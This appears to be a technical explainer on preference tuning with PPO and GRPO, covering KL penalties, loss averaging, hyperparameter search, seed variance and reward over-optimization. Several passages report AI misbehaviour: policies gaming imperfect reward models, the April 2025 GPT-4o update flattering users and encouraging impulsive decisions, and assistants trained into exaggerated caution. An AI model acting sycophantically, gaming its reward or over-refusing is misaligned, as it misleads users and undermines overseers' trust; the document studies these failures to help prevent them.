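Doubling every score has the same effect on the objective as halving the KL coefficient β, so β is hard to interpret without the scale of the scores. Huang and colleagues used β = 0.05 for all their models. On held-out comparisons, scores from the 2.8-billion-parameter reward models had an average standard deviation of 1.36, and scores from the largest had one of 1.91. Relative to the spread of scores, the same coefficient was therefore about 40% stronger for the 2.8-billion-parameter policies than for the largest.

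They shifted each reward model's scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. They also *whitened* the advantages by subtracting the batch's average and dividing by its standard deviation. GRPO divides within each prompt, but whitening divides over the whole batch, so small differences between a prompt's completions stay small relative to the differences on other prompts.

In tests, an optional step that divides the rewards by their standard deviation in each batch led to shorter summaries, which the judge, GPT-3.5, preferred less often. Summaries of equal length were about equally good with and without the step, so it lowered the overall win rate mainly by making summaries shorter.

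#### End-of-text tokens

A model ends its answer by producing an end-of-text token. Answers in a batch have different lengths, so the software fills the shorter ones with padding. Developers often use the end-of-text token as padding too. Training ignores padding, so it also ignores the token that ends the answer, and the model never learns to stop.

Huang and colleagues' reward model gave a meaningful score only at the end-of-text token. If a summary lacked that token, they replaced its score with −1. This is a penalty as long as complete summaries usually score above −1, which depends on how the scores are normalised. In one published example, a complete summary by the supervised model scored −3.4, so a summary of the same prompt that never ended would have received a higher reward.

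In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with a new algorithm on learned rewards, and subtracted a fixed amount from the score of any completion that reached the length limit. Verma warns that padding can enter the loss when an answer lacks an end-of-text token, a related error that causes no visible failure.

#### Where the KL penalty enters

In early PPO recipes, where the penalty is part of the reward, a token also bears some of the cost of the drift that follows it. In GRPO, where the penalty is a separate term in the loss, it affects only the token itself. Shao and colleagues estimate the divergence in that term for each sampled token as

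$$\hat k=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta},\qquad \nabla_\theta \hat k=\Big(1-\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

Averaged over the policy's samples, this estimate equals the KL divergence, but its gradient doesn't equal the gradient of the KL divergence. The correct gradient multiplies ∇log π_θ by log(π_θ/π_ref). The two factors compare as follows:

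| Token's probability relative to the reference model | Correct factor | Factor in GRPO's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as high | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 times as high | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| One tenth | −2.30 | −9.00 |

The two penalties are nearly the same when the policy is close to the reference model. Further away, GRPO's version pulls hard on tokens that the policy has almost stopped producing, but its pull on tokens that the policy overproduces never exceeds 1. Overproduced answers are the greater danger in preference tuning because they include the ones that the reward model scores too highly. Verma also notes the faulty gradient and recommends putting the plain log-ratio into the reward.

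### How the code averages the token losses

Each token has its own loss, and the code has to combine them into a single number. Take a batch with one answer of 5 tokens and one of 10. There are three common ways to average:

| Method | Weight per token, short answer | Weight per token, long answer | Total weight, short answer | Total weight, long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average each answer, then average the answers | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
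| Average all 15 tokens together | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Divide by a fixed length, here 10, then by the number of answers | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

GRPO originally divided each answer's loss by its length. If two bad answers both have an advantage of −1 and one is twice as long, each token in the longer answer gets half the penalty. Training therefore discourages long bad answers less than short ones, and bad answers can grow longer over time. Among good answers, training reinforces each token more strongly in the short ones.

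The PPO code of Brown and colleagues averages over all tokens in a batch, which weights each token equally but gives long answers more total influence. It also makes a token's weight depend on the other answers in the batch. If a batch contains a 5-token answer and a 10-token answer, each token has a weight of about 0.067. If the longer answer had 45 tokens, each token's weight would be 0.02. Dividing by a fixed length avoids this dependence, but the whole update then grows as answers get longer.

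Even a change made only to save memory can alter the averaging. Suppose the developer wants to average all 15 tokens, but the graphics processor can hold only one answer at a time. If the code averages the tokens of each answer and then averages the two results, the weights become 0.100 and 0.050, as in the first row. Verma lists averaging and advantage normalisation among the reasons the same experiment gives different numbers in different training programs.

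### Why the settings interact

In ordinary training, developers often raise the learning rate when they increase the batch size, because a larger batch gives a less noisy gradient and allows bigger steps. With PPO's clipping, a higher learning rate does not fully compensate for the larger batch.

Suppose a developer generates 2,048 completions in total and trains several times on each batch. With a clip range of 0.2, clipping removes the gradient of a good token once it is 20% more probable than when the policy sampled it. If each batch takes the token exactly to this limit, 8 batches of 256 completions make it 1.2⁸ = 4.3 times as probable, but 4 batches of 512 make it only 1.2⁴ = 2.1 times as probable. Doubling the learning rate brings the token to the limit sooner without raising the limit. Widening the clip range to 0.44 would restore the factor of 4.3 with 4 batches, since 1.44⁴ = 4.3,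 but would also allow larger steps in each batch.

These figures are approximate because a large update can overshoot the limit, and updates for other tokens also move the probability. With only one update per batch, the ratio is still 1 when the algorithm computes the gradient, so clipping has no effect and adjusting the learning rate can make up for more of the change.

The learning rate also has to suit the number of updates. Huang and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁶, while Brown and colleagues' default was 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, nearly five times as high. Both groups trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on the same summarisation task, but Huang and colleagues sampled a million completions in batches of 512 and made about 7,800 updates, while Brown and colleagues sampled 75,000 in batches of 192 and made about 1,600. Both lowered the rate steadily during the run. Added up over all updates, the learning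 rates come to about 0.012 and 0.011 respectively. An optimiser such as Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most in each update, so this sum limits how far a weight can move in total. The close match may be a coincidence, but it shows that very different learning rates can allow a similar amount of change.

The schedule matters for the same reason. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that starting rates of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked better with a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate during the run, than with a constant rate. A cosine schedule that ends near zero roughly halves the average rate, so part of its advantage at high starting rates may simply come from smaller steps. (Lowering the rate during a run is also one of the proposed cures for the mismatch between sampling and training software.)

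### How much tuning improved the results

Chen and colleagues measured how much searching for better settings helps. They trained three models with GRPO on tasks with checkable answers, starting with the VeRL framework's recommended settings. Their search method then varied the learning rate and its schedule, the clip range, the limit on gradient size, the KL coefficient and the number of completions per prompt.

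| Model | GSM8K, default settings | GSM8K, after the search | MATH, default settings | MATH, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 87.1% | 23.0% | 48.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.5% | 88.2% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 93.0% | 94.8% | 70.2% | 71.8% |

The same default settings were poor for Llama and nearly as good as the tuned ones for the largest Qwen model. Llama's 20-point gain may exaggerate the value of tuning, however. Meta reported 84.5% on GSM8K for this model before any such training, with eight worked examples in the prompt. The default run may therefore have damaged the model or failed to teach it the expected answer format. In either case, part of the gain would be a recovery of abilities the model already had.

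Tuning helped more on difficult problems. For Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy on the easiest of MATH's five levels rose only from 91.1% to 91.3%, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from 38.8% to 46.1%. The easy problems left little room for improvement, so testing on them can make a run look insensitive to its settings.

Searching for better settings does not guarantee an improvement. Given the same 48 hours, BOHB, an established search method, found settings for Qwen-2.5-7B that scored 81.7% on GSM8K, less than the default settings scored. On MATH, it reached 70.3% with the same model and beat Chen and colleagues' method.

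Settings that suit one task can also be useless on another. Fang and colleagues applied a GRPO recipe they had tuned on other tasks to four new tasks with checkable answers. It raised Qwen3-4B from 16.9% to 33.0% on chemistry problems and from 31.6% to 39.0% on questions about scientific papers. On WildSci, a set of science questions, the model went from 53.6% before training to 53.2% after. That drop is well within chance for 500 test questions, but the training clearly brought no useful gain. A random search over settings reached 55.8%.

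### The KL coefficient in two studies

Chen and colleagues also changed one setting at a time while training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. The learning rate had the largest effect. Accuracy rose with the rate up to 10⁻⁶ and fell beyond it. The KL coefficient had the smallest effect, with no clear differences between the values they tried.

Fang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They built a system in which language-model agents read the measurements from a run, choose a saved version of the policy and continue training it with new settings. In the best sequences on the four tasks, the agents changed settings 13 times. They changed the KL coefficient in 12 of those, more often than any other setting.

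Chen and colleagues measured how the final score depends on a value that stays fixed, while Fang and colleagues counted how often an agent adjusted a value during training. An agent can change a setting often even if each change has little effect. The agents usually changed several settings together, so the counts don't show which change helped. In the chemistry run, for example, the measured divergence suddenly grew 16-fold as answers became longer. The agents raised the KL coefficient fivefold, and the validation score rose from 31.0% to 33.2%. The agents' instructions also included a hint about when to raise the KL coefficient, which may have drawn their attention to it.

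The weak effect that Chen and colleagues found is to be expected for β between 0.0005 and 0.005, the range they tested. If their software uses the GRPO penalty described above, the pull on an overproduced token is at most β. Even at 0.005, this is 200 times weaker than the push from an advantage of 1. Larger values can do harm. Fang and colleagues describe 0.01 as a poor starting value for their setup, where the final score rose from 51.5% to 56.1% when the search could discard the first run and start again.

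Neither result applies directly to preference tuning, where coefficients are often ten or more times larger and the penalty has to protect against an imperfect reward model. At β = 0.05, an answer with a log-ratio of 20 loses one point of reward, which is a large part of the usual spread in scores. In the preference-tuning runs of Lin and colleagues, the coefficient determined whether the policy improved or collapsed.

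### Differences between runs with the same settings

A difference between two settings means little if repeating a run with a new random seed changes the result just as much. Two GRPO runs by Lee and colleagues differed only in their seeds but ended about 25 points apart, more than the gain from tuning Llama on GSM8K.

Huang and colleagues ran preference tuning with four random seeds for each model size. Two of the 1-billion-parameter policies drifted far from their starting point, with KL divergences of around 50 and 85. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The best 6.9-billion-parameter policy won nearly 80% of its comparisons.

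The optimiser may not have caused these two failures, because the seeds also affected the supervised model and the reward model. The accuracy of the reward models varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. But the 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% for the next size up. Optimising such a reward well could still produce summaries that the judge rated poorly, and both failed runs did reach a higher reward after subtracting the KL penalty. The experiment shows that a whole recipe can give very different results with different seeds, but not how much of the difference comes from PPO.

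Evaluation also adds noise. Verma compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, one trained with BF16 weights and the other with weights compressed to 4 bits. With one seed, the BF16 version was ahead by 6.7 points, or two of the 30 problems. Over four seeds, it was 2.5 points behind, and Verma withdrew the claim. The seeds appear to have changed only how answers were sampled, not the training. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 30 problems, its score has a standard deviation of about 9 points, so the reversal is unsurprising. Differences between training runs would add more variation.

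Searching through many settings makes the problem worse. Suppose that 20 settings are equally good and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of the 20 results will be 3.7 points above the true value. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by training the chosen settings again before the final test. BOHB may have selected settings that did worse than the default because their earlier result was partly luck. The 20-point gain for Llama is too large to be explained by noise of this size, but the 1.8-point gain for Qwen-3-14B could be mostly chance. It would take repeated runs with both sets of settings to find out.

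### Runs that needed little tuning

Some preference-tuning studies provide evidence against the claim that PPO needs careful adjustment. OpenAI's original summarisation project searched for separate learning rates for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO. Huang and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for all three steps and all three model sizes, without a search. Apart from the two failures at the smallest size, larger models gave better results, as in the original work.

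Brown and colleagues tested several learning rates around the default of TRL, Hugging Face's training library, using 1-billion-parameter policies and learned rewards for summarisation and dialogue. The learning rate mattered, since differences between the rates remained after smoothing out the noise, but the default was a good choice for both tasks and a search would have gained little. They also found that λ = 0.95 was close to the best value, in contrast to the λ = 1 of Ahmadian and colleagues, but they varied λ only with their new algorithm, not with PPO. They ran few repeats, and rewards changed so irregularly with the KL coefficient that they attributed much of the pattern to noise.

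Brown and colleagues point out that other people had already optimised the TRL defaults for PPO, so these defaults can work well even if PPO is sensitive to its settings. Their evidence therefore supports reusing a recipe on similar models and tasks, but is a weaker guide to new kinds of task.

A learning rate that works in one setup can fail in another. Brown and colleagues had good results at 1.41 × 10⁻⁵. Chen and colleagues found that results for their small Qwen model declined above 10⁻⁶, and Verma reports that 10⁻⁵ makes small models collapse within about 30 steps. The runs differ in their reward, KL coefficient, schedule and model, and no experiment separates the effects of these differences. One plausible explanation is that Brown and colleagues used a KL coefficient 50 times as large as the VeRL default, which would keep the policy closer to the reference model.

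### From small models to large ones

Tuning would take much less compute if developers could find good settings on a small model and use them for a large one. The search method of Chen and colleagues relies on settings carrying over in this way. It tries most settings on a model of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters from the same family as the target model, and trains the target model only at the end.

To check the assumption, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same five randomly chosen sets of settings. The two models' rankings of these sets differed only by a swap of two neighbours (a Spearman correlation of 0.90). Random rankings would agree at least this well about 4% of the time, so the relationship is probably real, but five sets are too few to show where it fails to hold.

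In one known failure, learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁶ sometimes looked promising on the small model but led to overfitting on the large one. Chen and colleagues found that settings with little influence, such as the KL coefficient, generally transferred better than influential ones, such as the learning rate and clip range. Unfortunately, the influential settings are the ones most worth tuning. A sensible compromise is to use the small model to rule out bad settings and then test a few learning rates on the large one.

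Short runs can mislead in a similar way. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the progress of runs with verifiable rewards to an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the starting performance, C is the amount of computation, and A is the performance that the curve approaches as C grows. C_mid is the computation at which half of the total gain has been made, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. For example, suppose two recipes both have R₀ = 0 and B = 1. The first has A = 0.6 and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor working for one hour), and the second has A = 0.7 and C_mid = 3,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first leads by 0.30 to 0.18. The second overtakes it at 11,000 GPU-hours and leads by 0.64 to 0.58 at 30,000, so a developer who compared the recipes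 after 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong one for a long run.

Khatri and colleagues found that loss averaging, advantage normalisation and the choice of off-policy algorithm mainly affected how quickly a run improved, while other choices also changed its final performance. They used the curves to design a recipe, ScaleRL, and predicted its performance in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours from the early part of training. This shows that progress can be predictable once a recipe is stable, but it is weaker evidence that settings carry over from a small model to a large one. They did not test preference tuning.

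### What tuning costs

The compute a search needs depends mostly on how long each run takes. Chen and colleagues allowed 48 hours for tuning Qwen-2.5-7B. In that time, random search could test only about 5 sets of settings, at 8.8 hours per trial. BOHB, which stops poor trials early, took 2.2 hours per trial and could test about 22. With the small model, a trial took 0.59 hours, so the search could test about 80. On two graphics processors, the whole search used about 96 GPU-hours.

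Fang and colleagues used far more compute, although they trained only LoRA weights on 5,000 examples. Their agents' searches took 4,159 to 10,013 GPU-hours per task, and conventional searches took 4,543 to 16,846. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the agents' searches would cost roughly $8,000 to $20,000 per task. The agents stopped about 62% of the trials early, which saves money but may discard recipes that start slowly and end well.

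Brown and colleagues did preference tuning with 1-billion-parameter models. Each run took about 20 GPU-hours, and they still did not have enough compute for large searches or many repeats. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, and each run took 768 GPU-hours. At that scale, testing 20 sets of settings once would take about 15,000 GPU-hours. Testing each set with three seeds, the minimum that Verma recommends, would take about 46,000.

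Developing a new recipe can take even more compute. The experiments behind ScaleRL used over 400,000 GPU-hours. Developers who reuse a published recipe avoid most of this compute but still have to check that the recipe suits their model, reward and data.

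## Why a rising reward does not show success

Preference tuning has no equivalent to the loss on held-out examples, which shows whether training is working in supervised learning. A spam filter's loss on messages left out of training measures how well it identifies spam, and developers can compare the loss from week to week because the messages and labels stay the same.

In preference tuning, the loss is almost useless as a measure of progress because its target changes with the policy. At the first update on each batch, the policy part of GRPO's loss is minus the average advantage, which is zero whether the completions are good or bad. The same is true of PPO with whitened advantages. GRPO's KL term grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, so the total loss can rise while the answers improve.

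A normal-looking loss doesn't even show that the code is correct. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in TRL's GRPO code, where a correction to the KL term used a completion's average ratio instead of each token's own ratio. The loss fell as usual, and a contributor found the error only when comparing the code with DeepSeek's specification.

The reward curve is more informative, but it shows only how well the policy satisfies the reward model.

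### Over-optimization and overfitting

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overfitting from over-optimization. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. Over-optimization happens when a policy gets better at earning a reward that doesn't quite measure what was intended, and the higher reward often carries over to new prompts. Measuring reward on held-out prompts therefore reveals overfitting but can miss over-optimization completely.

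An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this happens. A prompt has three possible answers with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference model produces them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward model's score gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to a misleading feature, such as a confident tone. Only the worst answer has this feature, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

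If people compared pairs of different answers from the reference model, this reward model would order 92% of them correctly. The optimal policy at different KL coefficients looks like this:

| KL coefficient | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
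| 0.04 | 66% | 1% | 33% | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The score rises with each row of the table. True quality rises at first because optimisation mostly moves probability from the middle answer to the best one. Quality then falls as probability shifts to the rare, overrated answer.

### The experiment with a gold reward model

Measuring this effect with people would take very many comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of completions labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

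In both cases, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, with different values for the two methods. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient, which was zero in most of the runs. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

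$$\alpha-2\beta d=0\;\Rightarrow\; d^{*}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\quad R^{*}=\frac{\alpha^{2}}{4\beta}$$

$$\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\;\Rightarrow\; d^{*}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\quad R^{*}=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, with a gain of 1.25. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 completions. If α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e² ≈ 7.4, a divergence of about 55, with a gain of 1.48. The gain falls to 1.24 at a divergence of 144 and to zero at about 400.

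Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning reached the same proxy score as best-of-n at a much higher KL divergence, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

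Individual prompts vary a lot around these averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 completions by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Few people would rank the pothole above the sponge, which illustrates that the gold model, too, only approximates human judgment.

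#### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in the scores cannot by themselves explain the decline. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain in quality}]=\text{gain in score}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var(quality)}}{\mathrm{Var(quality)}+\mathrm{Var(noise)}}$$

If the variance in quality is twice the variance in noise, two-thirds of any gain in score is a real gain in quality. The reward curve then overstates the improvement, but quality never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in quality that does occur to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

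### Separate reward models for training and testing

Anthropic's researchers looked for the same problem a few months earlier without a gold model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They trained the policy on one model's scores and used the other model only to measure its progress. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model scored the policy lower than the first did. Lambert puts the start of this divergence at about 150,000 training samples. The scores agreed for longer when the reward models were larger.

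The test requires no new comparisons, but it detects only errors that differ between the two halves. If the people who made the comparisons tended to favour confident answers, both reward models would learn to do so, and their scores would rise together. The researchers acknowledged that the two models might make the same errors. They also had crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy. These comparisons showed that the policies improved substantially, but not by the amount the reward model predicted.

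Different qualities can peak at different times in training. In earlier runs, the policies had learned to answer even slightly sensitive questions with exaggerated caution, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were at the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores could still rise. A single reward curve would have shown only steady progress.

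### What newer experiments confirm and revise

The rise and fall also occurs with current models and with rubrics instead of a trained reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o mini to judge the answers. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, graded answers to a separate set of questions.

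On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score on the same answers rose to 72%. The researchers also tested *rubric dropout*, which removes a random part of each rubric at every step so that the policy cannot rely on any one criterion.

| Questions | Criteria dropped | Training reward, steps 400–600 | Stronger judge, peak | Stronger judge, steps 400–600 |
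|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 98.0% | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | About half | 97.6% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 94.8% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About half | 95.7% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The training reward was close to its maximum in all four runs and did not reflect the 17-point difference between the peak and the later average on science questions. Since both judges are language models, the experiment doesn't show directly that people would have liked the later answers less. However, a judge with a constant bias would not produce a falling curve, and the researchers found template-like shortcuts in the answers.

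Verifiable rewards have a narrower version of the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check on the final answer rewards a lucky guess with invented steps as much as sound reasoning.

An imperfect reward does not always make quality rise to a peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of adding a constant to every score, which does no harm. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of selection methods such as best-of-n, in which quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

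Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model, they prove that the largest possible gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting policy gains nothing, because the comparisons hold no more information about which answers are good. The returns on data are also small. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by a factor of only about 1.4, even if every comparison is relevant to the prompt.

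The rule explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and Qwen3 proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The evidence is stronger for sharply diminishing returns than for this exact formula, since a plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. The tests used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled answers to imitate the optimal policy, without reinforcement learning or human judges. A divergence budget of log M, which is about 13 for 300,000 comparisons, therefore can't serve as a limit for a PPO run, where the same improvement takes much more divergence.

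### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a public product is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled out in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in detail how this happened.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

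The checks before release pointed the wrong way:

- Offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality among other things, generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
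- OpenAI had researchers working on related issues, but no evaluation in its release process measured sycophancy.

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive numbers and released the update. By Sunday, 27 April, the problem was clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first post on the incident, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

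The A/B tests were a weak check because they partly measured what the update had rewarded. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a policy that had learned to collect thumbs-ups would probably do well. Anthropic's second reward model had a similar weakness, since it could share the errors of the first. The OpenAI case is less clear as evidence about over-optimization, because OpenAI made several changes at once and published no reward curves. Its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed or whether a shorter run would have avoided the problem.

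Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy evaluations to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional trial phase for some releases. It also said it would improve its offline evaluations and describe known limitations when announcing updates.

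### A reward for goblins

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward used in that training was meant to identify good answers, but it accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other styles.

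OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model. The harm was trivial, but the case shows that an error in a reward for one narrow use can spread to other uses and persist in later models.

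### Remedies and their assumptions

A larger reward model helps if the errors come from limited capacity. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, as the proxy grew, α for reinforcement learning stayed almost the same and β shrank. In the earlier example, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 would move the peak from a divergence of 55 to about 400 and double its height. However, Gao and colleagues' proxies learned from a gold model whose labels were correct by definition. If users' ratings favour flattery, a larger reward model will learn that preference more accurately.

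Using several reward models helps if their errors are independent. A developer can average their scores or use the lowest one, so that an answer has to satisfy all of them. Suppose each of four reward models has a 10% chance of overrating a certain kind of bad answer. If the errors are independent, all four make the mistake only once in 10,000 cases, but if the errors have the same cause, the probability stays at 10%. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors. Aouad and colleagues count such ensembles among the useful countermeasures, and cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues which found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Developers also have to train and run the extra models. Rubric dropout imitates an ensemble without the extra models, but the science score still fell by 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5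 without dropout.

Early stopping works if the developer can tell when quality peaks. In Yang and colleagues' ordinary science run, stopping at the best checkpoint would have given 67.5%, ten points more than the dropout run averaged late in training. But they could see the peak only because a second, more expensive judge also scored the checkpoints. The reward curve doesn't bend at the peak, and developers can't use Gao and colleagues' formulas to predict it because fitting α and β requires gold scores. In practice, developers have to save checkpoints and have people or a stronger judge compare them. A single stopping point may also be too late for one quality and too early for another, as with Anthropic's cautious assistants.

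The formula for reinforcement learning also predicts how much fresh comparisons should help. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and the reward model is retrained for each round while the formula's constants stay the same, the extra gain is βd log k. These assumptions are strong, and *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites 2025 work by Wolf and colleagues in which over-optimization persisted despite repeated rounds.

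A stronger KL penalty is the most common remedy, but it improves on early stopping only if it leads to better answers at the same divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that it did not. Runs with different penalties had the same gold score at the same divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which made the reward curve more misleading. Lambert, however, writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimization at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that their result might depend on their settings, so the question remains open. The penalty is also useful for preventing collapse, as Lin and colleagues showed in their preference-tuning runs.

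Limiting the divergence also assumes that a small change in the policy can do only a little harm. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a counterexample, a model trained with GRPO on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007. If this is an average per token, as GRPO software usually reports, the total for a 300-token answer would be about 2, still far below the divergences at which the gold score peaked in most PPO experiments. The sample is small, but accuracy continued to fall. By the end of training, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 of 320 questions and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

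## What other measurements can and cannot tell during training

Since the reward can rise while the answers get worse, developers also watch other measurements. A good one would have to meet five demands:

- It is cheap compared with the run itself.
- It is available at every training step.
- It gives a warning early enough to act on.
- It is tied to quality, so it changes when people would find the answers better or worse.
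- It is hard to game, so the policy cannot improve it without improving its answers.

No known measurement meets all five. The table gives a rough rating of the usual candidates.

| Measurement | Cheap | Every step | Early | Tied to quality | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | Yes | No | At first | No |
| KL divergence | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Entropy, answer length | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Weakly | No |
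| Clip fraction, gradient norm, critic's loss, probability gap | Yes | Yes | For optimiser faults | No | Mostly |
| Activations inside the network | Mostly | Yes | Perhaps | Partly | Until training uses them |
| Second reward model | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Language-model judge | Moderately | Rarely | No | Mostly | Partly |
| Benchmarks | Moderately | No | No | For the skills tested | Mostly |
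| Human comparisons | No | No | No | Yes | Mostly |

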